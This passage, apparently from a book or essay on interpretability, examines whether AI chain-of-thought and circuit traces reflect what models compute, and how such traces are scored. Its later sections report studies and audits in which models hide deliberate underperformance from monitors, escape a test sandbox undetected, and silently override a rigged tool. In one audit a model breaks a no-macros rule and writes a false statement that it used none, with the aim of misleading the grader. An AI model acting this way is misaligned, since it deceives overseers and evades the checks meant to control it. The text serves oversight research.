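
If a model gives the same answer to 80 of 100 questions without any of its written reasoning, the reasoning changed only 20 answers. Lanham and colleagues found that models relied on their written reasoning much more on some tasks than on others, and that larger models' reasoning was less faithful on most of the tasks studied.

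An unchanged answer is hard to interpret. The model may not have used the text, or it may have detected and corrected the false sentence about Oklahoma. The edits also leave the model with text that it wouldn't have written.

### Planting a hint

To check whether the text mentions what influenced the answer, a researcher has to know the influence in advance. The usual solution is to plant one:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
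2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a note that a professor favours it.
3. Keep the questions on which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought acknowledge the hint.

Models sometimes change their answers between runs, so the researcher also has to allow for switches that the hint didn't cause. If a model switches to the hinted option on 30 of 100 questions, and would have switched to it on 3 of those without the hint, then in about a tenth of the cases where the written reasoning seems to omit the hint's influence, the hint could have had none.

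Anthropic ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used 25% of the time, and the open model DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Someone reading the text would have missed the deciding influence in most cases. A chain of thought could omit the applicant's district in the same way.

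Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind replied the same year, in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, that a model needs hardly any reasoning to use a hint. It only has to copy a letter, so it can write anything beforehand. When they repeated earlier experiments but made the misbehaviour too difficult to carry out without written steps, the models revealed it in the text. The models could learn to hide their intentions, but only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people.

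Some reasoning has to appear in the text because of how a transformer is structured. Even the short calculation that Opus 4.5 did silently, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, took until its final layers, so a calculation with twenty such steps would probably run out of layers. If the model writes down a result, it can start the next step from the first layer again, but the text then has to contain that result in some form.

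This reply is persuasive for long plans and hard calculations. It doesn't help with the bank's question, because a model can respond to a district as easily as to a hint. Emmons and colleagues accept that unfaithful text is a serious problem for audits of bias.

### Carrying the one, and a cosine worked backwards

Hint tests compare a model's answers without examining its internal computation. Researchers can use an attribution graph to compare what the model wrote with that computation, as Lindsey and colleagues did for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

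In one case, the model added 36 and 59. The graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at roughly 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was the model's answer. When the researchers asked how it had got there, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

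That explanation is logical and gives the right result, but it describes a different procedure from the one the model used. The model presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and learned to add separately. This case shows that a model can misdescribe its own method. Because the model gave the explanation after its answer, the case doesn't show that reasoning written before an answer is misleading.

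The cosine case does concern reasoning written before the answer. The researchers asked Haiku to take the cosine of a large number, multiply it by 5 and round down, and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku can't reliably compute such a cosine in its head. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, multiplied by 5 and got 4. According to the graph, the model had worked backwards to 0.8 from the suggested answer and the 5 it was about to multiply by (4 ÷ 5 = 0.8), although it wrote the steps as if it had found the cosine first. In a similar problem with the square root of 0.64, which the model can work out, the graph showed it computing 0.8 from the number in the question.

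An editing test would probably have missed this. If a researcher had changed 0.8 to 0.6, the model would presumably have answered 3, so the written step did influence the answer. The text was misleading only because it left out where the 0.8 came from.

The order of the words can be misleading in poetry too. Haiku completed the same "grab it" couplet as Opus 4.6, and its features for "rabbit" were also active at the line break. Changing those features there affected the final word, but changing them at other positions had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. A model can therefore select the ending of a passage before writing the words that lead to it, and the same could happen in an argument.

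All these cases come from prompts on which the graphs worked well, so they show that written and internal steps can differ but not how often they do.

### Scoring the gap with circuits

To find out how often a model's written reasoning differs from its internal computation, researchers would need to check many chains of thought without examining each graph by hand. In May 2026, Shen, Tan and colleagues proposed an automatic method, CIE-Scorer, in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*. They tested it on reasoning from Llama 3.1 8B.

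The method starts by choosing which tokens in each sentence to trace. It discards those about which the model was most certain. For each remaining token, it substitutes another word, lets the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measures how much the meaning and the model's later predictions change. The score for a token is

importance = N × (1 + βH)

N is the size of the change, H is the model's uncertainty about the token, and β sets how much the uncertainty counts. The method then uses the few highest-scoring tokens to build an attribution graph for the sentence.

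Next, a small neural network compresses each sentence's graph into a vector, which represents the internal evidence. The average of the model's activations over the same sentence, at one middle layer, represents the written evidence. The method links the sentences in each set according to their order and similarity, and calculates a distance between the two resulting networks of sentences:

distance = min over π of Σ [ α (A₁(i, j) − A₂(k, l))² + (1 − α) ‖X₁(i) − X₂(k)‖² ] π_ik π_jl

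X₁ and X₂ are the sentence vectors, and A₁ and A₂ hold the strengths of the links between sentences. The matrix π matches sentences in one network with sentences in the other, and the formula uses the best match. The distance is large if matched sentences have different content or if they depend on one another in different ways, and α sets the relative weight of these two differences. Training on labelled examples makes the distance small for faithful reasoning and large for unfaithful reasoning. A chain of thought counts as unfaithful if its distance exceeds a threshold.

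The table compares the method's accuracy with that of some alternatives on four sets of questions. CRV is an earlier method that traces circuits for every token.

| Method | Logic | Common misconceptions | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding mistakes to the text | 57.5% | 51.1% | 71.6% | 46.4% |
| Language model as judge | 52.9% | 61.1% | 73.7% | 70.2% |
| CRV | Out of memory | 68.0% | 63.0% | Out of memory |
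| CIE-Scorer | 69.0% | 78.0% | 77.0% | 78.0% |

CIE-Scorer is the most accurate on every set, but it misclassifies between 22% and 31% of the chains. In mathematics, it leads a text-only judge by only 3.3 points. Detectors also transfer poorly between mathematics and other subjects.

The labels are a bigger problem than the error rate. People assigned them by looking for visible signs, such as reasoning that seemed to justify an answer already chosen, and nobody checked the labels against a confirmed account of what the model computed. The accuracy therefore measures agreement with human readers, who could easily have accepted something like the cosine calculation. Also, an attribution graph for a sentence shows only how the model came to write that sentence, which may differ from how it reached its answer.

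CIE-Scorer takes much less computation than CRV because it traces only selected tokens. Shen and colleagues traced 62% to 69% fewer tokens and cut peak memory use by about half. Running time fell by 68% and 47% on the two sets that CRV could handle. On the others, CRV ran out of memory even with an 80-gigabyte graphics processor. But CIE-Scorer still needs a graph for every sentence in a chain of thought, and it has to rewrite part of the sentence for every candidate token. The auditor would also first need transcoders trained for that model.

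### Less text to read

The newest models often write less, which makes the text less useful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial fall in monitorability compared with earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is the degree to which an observer can tell what an AI system is doing from the available evidence. In OpenAI's tests, a second model reads the chain of thought and answers a question about what the first model did, for example whether a hint changed its answer or whether it cheated on a coding task. The measure is

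g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the honest work.

Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to Astra's shorter chains of thought, some of them empty, which left out evidence the monitor needed. The gap mostly closed with longer reasoning, except in a test on health questions. There, a planted opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that seemed independent of that opinion, the same failure as in the hint study. However, Astra cited the planted information in its final answers more often than Sol did, so an auditor should read the final answers as well as the reasoning.

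Astra's wording was also a little harder to judge. In coding tasks that the models could complete only by cheating, Sol tended to describe its workaround as bypassing the constraint, while Astra often described it as ordinary restructuring of the code. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment.

Astra writes less partly because it needs fewer written steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models competition mathematics problems and did not let them write any steps. It estimated that Sol's success rate dropped to 50% on problems that take a person 3.6 minutes, and Astra's on problems that take 30.9 minutes. AISI's December report gives similar figures, about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 for the models it had tested before, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The 30.9-minute estimate may be somewhat too high if Astra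 had seen some of the problems in training, though contamination would have to be extensive to explain a jump this large.

Emmons and colleagues' defence of written reasoning applies only to tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning. If Astra can solve half-hour problems without doing so, the defence applies to far fewer tasks for Astra than it did for Sol.

The trend will probably continue, because it seems to come from ordinary progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when the base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. Some changes in architecture have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collected more evidence of the link with perplexity and called on all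 leading laboratories to publish their own figures.

### Text that a model can shape

Even a long chain of thought is weaker evidence if the model can control what it writes there. OpenAI measured this control by giving models a problem and an instruction about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or alternating capital and lowercase letters. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%.

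In one example, the models were asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. The two older models discussed the instruction and then named a candidate. Astra's visible reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, which had nothing to do with the answer, but Astra then answered correctly.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra could use this control to avoid detection. The researchers told it to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly 100% of Sol's. In another experiment, they instructed Astra to attack a decoy server. The monitor caught every successful attack when the prompt didn't mention monitoring, but substantially fewer when it did, even though the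 prompt didn't ask Astra to hide anything. Some of the successful attacks after that prompt came with no written reasoning. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every successful attack.

These experiments show what Astra can do when researchers tell it to misbehave, but they provide little evidence of how often it would do so unprompted. Astra also failed to hide its work when the researchers asked it to secretly solve a mathematics problem during a programming task. They chose problems for which it needs between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, and a monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions detected the hidden work every time. This supports Emmons and colleagues' claim that a model can't easily hide reasoning it has to write down.

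Outsiders may have even less evidence, because they often see only a summary of the reasoning. When AISI tested Astra on long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

### What reading the text can still settle

Anthropic's models are changing in the same direction. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, solves more problems without writing out its steps. Access to Mythos is restricted, but the finding probably also applies to the publicly available Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model. In AISI's December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

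Monitoring a model's actions is one alternative to reading its reasoning, but AISI's tests of Mythos 5.2 show that this has limits too. AISI asked models to break out of a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can access, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest simulated sandbox, 凤凰网科技 reports, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

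A log of actions is of little use for tracing a loan decision, because the only action is the answer. A loan officer might need ten minutes to assess an application. Nobody has shown that the half-hour figure for mathematics applies to such judgements, but if it does, a model like Astra could reach its decision without writing out any reasoning. Any reasoning it did write would be optional, so the auditor would need evidence from inside the model to find out whether and how the district affected the decision.

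To judge how much weight to give the text, the auditor could rerun the application with written reasoning switched off. If the model then fails or gives a different answer, the original answer probably depended partly on the text, which is then worth reading closely. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the text. OpenAI ran Astra in this mode for its own tests but has no current plans to offer the mode to outsiders.

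## Measuring whether a trace is accurate and complete

Suppose the auditor can examine the bank's model internally and produces a trace in which the applicant's district contributes to the refusal. The bank could reply that the trace is wrong, or that it covers only a small part of what the model did. Settling the dispute requires measurements that both sides accept, and the field has few. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers judge SAEs by reconstruction error, circuits by how much of a behaviour they recover, and steering directions by how far they shift the output, although people use all three to steer models. Their November 2026 survey proposes five dimensions for evaluating any such method.

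| Dimension | What it measures | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether a method's importance scores match the effects of real interventions | Correlate the scores with the effects of ablation |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the trace accounts for | Run the model on rebuilt activations and see how much performance survives |
| Stability | Whether findings survive changes that shouldn't matter | Repeat with other random seeds or reworded prompts |
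| Causal validity | Whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific | Ablate them, then ablate everything else |
| Human interpretability | Whether people can understand and use the explanation | Ask people to predict the model's answers with and without it |

### What a high score leaves open

Let M be the model's average performance on some behaviour, for instance the logit of the right state capital minus that of another city, averaged over many questions. For a set of components S, causal validity rests mainly on two formulas:

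necessity = 1 − M(S ablated) / M(intact model)

sufficiency = M(everything except S ablated) / M(intact model)

If M is 4 for the intact model, 1 without S and 3.6 with S alone, the necessity of S is 0.75 and its sufficiency is 0.9. Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explain 60% to 80% of the variance in a behaviour.

A high necessity score doesn't show that S has any special connection to capitals. An ablation that stops the model from processing English will also stop it from naming capitals. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend ablating random sets of the same size for comparison, and measuring specificity:

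specificity = |effect on the target behaviour| / sum of |effects| on the target and control behaviours

If ablating S lowers the score by 3 on capitals and by 0.5 on each of two control tasks, the specificity is 3/(3 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 0.75. But the researcher chooses the control tasks, so S may look specific to capitals only because the controls left out another task that depends on it, such as one about rivers.

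S can have a high sufficiency score even if the intact model doesn't rely on it, as the rival circuits for the indirect-object task showed. Large errors can also cancel out in the average. If the intact model scores 4 on every question, and S alone scores 8 on half of them and 0 on the rest, the sufficiency is a perfect 1.

Averages cause a similar problem in ablation tests. An average drop of 3 could come from a drop of 12 on a quarter of the prompts and no change on the rest. Barez and colleagues' measure of coverage would show this, because it is the share of prompts on which ablating S has at least some minimum effect. In this example, coverage would be 25%.

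SAEs and transcoders rebuild activations or layer outputs, so they need a different measure. Researchers record the model's loss (how badly it predicts text) with the original activations, with the rebuilt ones, and with the activations ablated.

loss recovery = (L_rebuilt − L_ablated) / (L_original − L_ablated)

Suppose the loss is 2 for the original model, 2.4 for the rebuilt version and 7 after ablation. The loss recovery is then (7 − 2.4)/(7 − 2), or 0.92. If a gentler ablation raises the loss only to 3, the same reconstruction scores 0.6. A high score may therefore reflect a harsh ablation more than a good reconstruction. The loss is also an average over a large amount of text, so the missing 8% could include whatever the audited decision depended on.

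To measure attribution faithfulness, researchers correlate a method's importance scores with the actual effects of interventions. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 correlate perfectly with true effects of 2, 4 and 6 but underestimate each one by half, so Barez and colleagues also measure the average error.

For stability, one of their formulas compares the effect s of ablating S across different wordings of the same prompt:

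consistency = 1 − variance of s / average of s²

Effects of 3 and 1 on two wordings give a stability score of 1 − 1/5, or 0.8, while effects of 2 and −2 give a score of 0. A method can be perfectly stable and still wrong, like a saliency map that always traces the edges in a photograph.

Barez and colleagues accept that other formulas may suit particular cases better, and that their framework has no principled thresholds for success. Running all five kinds of test also takes a lot of resources, perhaps too many for large studies.

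### Networks with a known circuit

These tests mostly compare a trace with interventions on the same model, because nobody knows the correct trace for an ordinary language model. Researchers can also test a method on networks built to contain a known algorithm. The tool Tracr compiles a program into a transformer's weights, so the correct trace follows from the program. InterpBench provides 86 semi-synthetic transformers with known circuits. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a method recover known mechanisms like these before anyone applies it to an opaque model.

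Passing such a test is a reasonable minimum, but constructed networks may be easier to trace than models that learned from ordinary text. Khadka instead compared circuits traced in GPT-2 small with those that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. Across six behaviours, the traced circuits contained 42 of the 44 attention heads that the earlier work had named. But each circuit had between 480 and 1,175 connections, and a circuit that included every head in the model would have scored 44 out of 44. A check against a known circuit should therefore also count the components in the traced circuit that don't belong.

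### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, lets researchers compare methods on the same tasks and models. Its circuit track has four tasks:

- the indirect-object task with Mary and John
- addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits
- multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, with the answer in the prompt
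- multiple-choice science questions at school level, from a collection called ARC

The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and MIB uses only combinations of model and task where the model gets at least 75% of the answers right. A second track tests whether methods can locate a variable inside a model.

In the circuit track, each method supplies circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's connections. With everything outside the circuit set to its value on a contrasting prompt, MIB computes a faithfulness ratio for each size:

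f = (score of circuit − score of empty circuit) / (score of full model − score of empty circuit)

Two metrics summarize f across circuit sizes. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, so 0 is best.

The two summaries can rank methods differently because f can exceed 1. A circuit may leave out components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, and so favour that answer more strongly than the full model does. If one method's circuits have f = 1.4 at every size and another's have f = 0.95, the first method scores better on CPR (1.4 against 0.95), but the second scores better on CMD (0.05 against 0.4, where lower is better). CMD is the better guide for an auditor, who wants to know what the model did rather than how well part of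 it could perform.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results on a hidden test set from a competition built on MIB. The table gives the lowest CMD that any listed method achieved on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Task | Lowest CMD | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Arithmetic | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Colour questions | 0.09 | 0.74 |
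| Science questions, easy | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| Science questions, hard | 0.18 | 0.74 |

By this measure, the methods had nearly solved the two simplest tasks by late 2025 but did less well on multiple-choice questions, which are more like real decisions. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues compared their scoring method with MIB's original results for Llama 3.1. Their method had the lowest CMD on three of the five tasks and the second lowest on the other two.

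High CPR scores are harder to interpret. Arad and colleagues list a score of 3.20 on the indirect-object task, which means that the circuits, averaged over the nine sizes, favoured the right name about three times as strongly as the full model did. *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026) compares a new method, JuntaLearner, with a recent one, Matryoshka Attribution. Matryoshka Attribution had a higher CPR on MIB, but most of its lead came from circuits that overshot the full model in this way, and it did worse on CMD.

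A low CMD doesn't guarantee the right connections either. The competition results include a network from InterpBench whose circuit is known, so MIB can check how well a method ranks that circuit's connections above the rest. Edge attribution patching scored 0.78 with average replacement values and 0.71 with integrated gradients. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the version with average replacement values had a much worse CMD, 0.29 against 0.03. One constructed network is weak evidence, but the reversed ranking is a reason to report several measures. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports them separately because they can disagree.

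The biggest improvements in the competition's track for locating variables came from non-linear mappings. A complex enough mapping can itself do the computation attributed to the network, so some of that progress may not reflect anything the models compute.

### Scores that prefer the worse circuit

A benchmark can identify the best method only if its scores favour better circuits. In October 2026, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether they do. The researchers compared pairs of circuits of the same size on two measures. The first was KL faithfulness, which is higher the closer a circuit's output probabilities are to the model's:

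F = −average of KL(model's probabilities ‖ circuit's probabilities)

The second measure was Q, the share of new prompts on which the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model. For one task, comparing years, Q was instead the share of correct answers. A pair of circuits counted as misranked if the one with the lower Q had the higher F.

Four automatic methods were each run with 30 random seeds on four tasks in pretrained language models. The activations outside each circuit came from another prompt. The worse circuit had the better KL faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

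Some of these misrankings are fairly harmless. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 55% and "John" 45%. One circuit gives them 90% and 10%, and another gives them 48% and 52%. The second circuit gets the answer wrong, but its probabilities are much closer to the model's, so it is reasonable for it to score better on KL faithfulness. In Geng and colleagues' misranked pairs, the circuit ranked higher was only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points worse on average, so many of these pairs were nearly tied.

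Replacing the outside activations with zeros did far more damage. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made rival circuits by swapping components in and out of known ones. On the task of comparing years, KL faithfulness with zeros ranked the worse circuit higher in 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points. On one InterpBench network, it ranked an altered circuit above the built-in algorithm in 71.7% of comparisons. Those altered circuits matched the model's answers 61 points less often on average.

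Using a different score doesn't solve the problem. The researchers made 15,948 comparisons among automatically discovered circuits in pretrained models, across three types of replacement. In 1,354 of them, the worse circuit scored better on all three measures (KL faithfulness, logit difference and probability difference).

Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. Replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, so a circuit can score well because it works well on these unusual inputs. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored the intact model's signals on some of the connections outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a set of connections whose restoration reversed the ranking, both on the prompts used in the search and on new ones. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough,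 with a median of 17 connections.

The search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, so 96 out of 100 is less remarkable than it sounds. The result still shows that a ranking can depend on a few connections that neither circuit includes. Geng and colleagues measured Q with replaced activations too, so Q shows only which circuit reproduces the answers better under those conditions, and the intact model may use neither circuit.

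### Circuits that get the model's mistakes right

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 prompts correctly and its circuit answers all 100 correctly. Despite agreeing with the model on 90 prompts, the circuit explains none of the model's ten mistakes, because it doesn't reproduce them. Someone using it to investigate a wrongful refusal would see how the model should have decided rather than why it refused.

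Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* that real circuits come close to this. They measured agreement separately on prompts a model got right and prompts it got wrong. GPT-2 small made 884 mistakes on 100,000 indirect-object sentences. The table shows how often four circuits gave the same answer as the model when everything outside the circuit was replaced with average values.

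| Circuit | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Found by hand, 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Picking one of the two names at random would reproduce half the mistakes, so all four circuits do worse than chance. The hand-found circuit preserves 95.6% of the model's preference for the right name on average, so this average does not reveal the problem.

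Mistakes are rare in this task, but circuits can match them poorly even when the search data contains many. For Gemma 2 2B on the hard science questions, 38.4% of the examples used to find the circuit were mistakes, yet a circuit with 1% of the connections matched 80.3% of the right answers and only 54.4% of the wrong ones. Giving mistakes half the total weight in an ACDC search on the indirect-object task raised agreement on them from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

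Another possible explanation is that models make mistakes mostly on close calls, where a small disturbance can flip the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing right and wrong answers with similar margins. Several of the gaps on science questions shrank. For Llama 3.1 on the hard questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections matched 80.0% of all right answers and 54.9% of mistakes, but only 46.7% of the right answers that were close calls. Close calls therefore explain part of the problem, but the gaps on the indirect-object task remained in every setting.

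The researchers then looked for what the hand-found circuit was missing. They added the outputs of omitted attention heads at particular token positions, 63 additions in all, and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new sentences. It reproduced 75.1% of the model's 225 mistakes, up from 14.2% for the original circuit. Random additions with the same structure reproduced at most 41.3%, and biasing the original circuit towards the wrong name reproduced 20.4%.

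The larger circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's mistakes but 106 fewer of its correct answers, so overall agreement with the model rose by only 31 sentences out of 26,000, about 0.1 percentage points. A researcher who looked only at overall agreement would have seen almost no reason to prefer the larger circuit.

Some of the missing computation involved the object that John gives away. When Zhang and colleagues changed the information coming from the object's position, as if "gave a bone to" had read "gave a snack to", the circuit returned to the right name on 107 of the 137 sentences. The object influenced the S-inhibition heads, which steer the later heads away from the repeated name. The original three-step account of this circuit describes how the model succeeds and gives the object no role, but someone tracing a particular mistake would need to know about the object's influence.

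Not every circuit has this weakness. One automatically discovered circuit for completing Python documentation in a small four-layer model reproduced 69.4% of the model's mistakes and 65.6% of its right answers. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting the two rates separately for several circuit sizes. They consider reproducing mistakes necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, because a circuit could give the same wrong answer as the model for a different reason.

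### Explanations and their readers

An accurate trace is of little use if nobody can understand it. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring its usefulness with an experiment:

explanation utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

If people correctly predict 60% of a model's answers without a trace and 72% after reading one, the trace's utility for prediction is 0.12. This gain doesn't show that the trace is accurate. A reader who learns from it that the model refuses most applicants from one district will predict refusals better, even if the rest of the trace is invented. Debugging utility is calculated the same way, but counts errors fixed instead of correct predictions. It is a harder test because the repair has to work on the model itself.

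There is little evidence of either kind. The best-known experiments, such as Hase and Bansal's, tested older, simpler explanations, which seldom helped. Circuits and attribution graphs might do better, but this needs testing. Barez and colleagues warn that such studies are expensive and that the choice of participants matters. A doctor may not understand an explanation that seems obvious to an interpretability researcher, and vice versa.

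Readers also need to agree on what an explanation means. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators judge whether each of 100 features concerns places. Each says yes to 10, and they give the same answer for 90. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so κ is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which is much less reassuring than 90% agreement.

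Experts can disagree about whole mechanisms as well as labels. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies, from 2023 and 2024, that reached seemingly credible but contradictory conclusions about how small networks perform group operations, an abstract kind of multiplication. A third study later found that each was partly right and that their results could not be compared directly because their methods differed.

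The greater danger is that people believe an explanation because it reads well. Lan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues in which automatic labelling found seemingly interpretable features even in transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. Barez and colleagues argue that current practice makes this worse, because researchers often show that an explanation is understandable but pay less attention to whether it matches the mechanism, which rewards persuasive explanations. An auditor could test for the problem by giving readers a real trace alongside a plausible false one. If readers find both equally convincing, their confidence in the real trace is weak evidence that it is accurate.

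### Auditing a circuit claim

In June 2026, Lan and colleagues proposed that the field develop shared guidelines for auditing claims like these. Researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results on a public platform, debate proposed guidelines there, and revise them as evidence came in. Software would track which results each claim depends on, so that if an assumption failed, every claim that relied on it would be in doubt.

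They illustrate this with an imaginary study that uses activation patching to find which components of a model cause it to flag possible heart attacks in short patient descriptions. Auditors check the study's prompts and code and reproduce its main results, but find that it measured success only by the probability of the word "urgent". Suppose a patch raises that probability from 10% to 20% and the probability of "non-urgent" from 20% to 40%. The probability of "urgent" has doubled, but "non-urgent" is still twice as likely as "urgent", so the patch hasn't changed the model's decision. When the auditors measure the difference in logits instead, several supposedly important components turn out to have little effect or the opposite effect. They reject the study's claim to have identified the responsible components, even though every reported number was reproducible.

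One objection is that the field is too young for standards. Lan and colleagues answer that early drafts would at least show where researchers disagree, and that passing an audit should count as only one piece of evidence. The objection has some merit, because a guideline written in June that required a high KL faithfulness score would have needed revising by October, when Geng and colleagues published their results. This favours easily revised guidelines over a fixed standard.

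Lan and colleagues also built a simple tool that uses a language model to check a written explanation of a circuit for evidence on ten points. They tried it on a toy claim about an indirect-object circuit.

| Point to check | Result |
|---|---|
| Claims a minimal or sparse circuit | Pass |
| Evidence that the circuit is sufficient | Pass |
| Evidence that it is necessary | Pass |
| The circuit is small | Pass |
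| It holds up on new or different data | Pass |
| The examples aren't cherry-picked | Pass |
| Interventions support the causal claim | Pass |
| Comparison with random or null baselines | Pass |
| Repeated with several random seeds | Fail |
| Alternatives explored when components tie during pruning | Fail |

The two failures matter because a pruning method often removes whichever component has the least effect. If two components tie, an arbitrary choice can determine the final circuit, and another run might produce a different circuit that works equally well. The auditor should ask for repeated runs before accepting one circuit as the explanation.

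The eight passes are weaker evidence than they look. The tool checks only whether the write-up contains evidence, so a write-up that misreports an experiment could still pass. The language model could also misread the text. In addition, the list doesn't include a check of whether a circuit reproduces the mistakes of the model it explains. A write-up of the hand-found circuit in GPT-2 small could pass on sufficiency even though the circuit reproduces only 15.2% of GPT-2 small's mistakes.

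## Traces in safety audits and incident investigations

Auditors have to work before the field agrees on how to score a trace, because companies must decide whether to release models and somebody must explain what happened after an incident. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) counts such explanations as part of oversight, and they are getting harder to produce now that models' written reasoning reveals less. Most of the published cases that use internal evidence come from Anthropic. Its researchers typically use internal readings to come up with a possible explanation, then look for another kind of evidence that could confirm or refute it.

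### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. To find out why, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their natural language autoencoder (NLA) on five such transcripts. In each one, the NLA's descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before it began, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The model seemed to have classified the user as a non-native English speaker. In the Russian case, the prompt mentioned vodka, but "Russian" appeared in the descriptions before that word. The model also still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

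This led the team to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The search is a strong check because it doesn't depend on the verbaliser. Retraining the model without those examples would show whether they were the whole cause.

In a second case, about honesty, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive.

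An attribution graph confirmed the first part. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the question, and they influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. But the graph does not show intent. The conclusion that the model planned no deception relies on finding no earlier descriptions of deception in the verbaliser's output, and a verbaliser can easily miss a concept.

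The team found a more troubling case when it audited another model, Claude Mythos Preview. In a task that prohibited macros, a kind of programming shortcut, the model used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had used none. According to the NLA, the model was thinking about how to mislead whoever graded the task, but it did not write this anywhere. The experiment in which Opus 4.6 gave even numbers for a reward supports this reading only indirectly, because it involved a different model and a much simpler task.

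### Unspoken awareness of being tested

If a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, the test is a poor guide to how it will behave in real use. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is also having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but one NLA description read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

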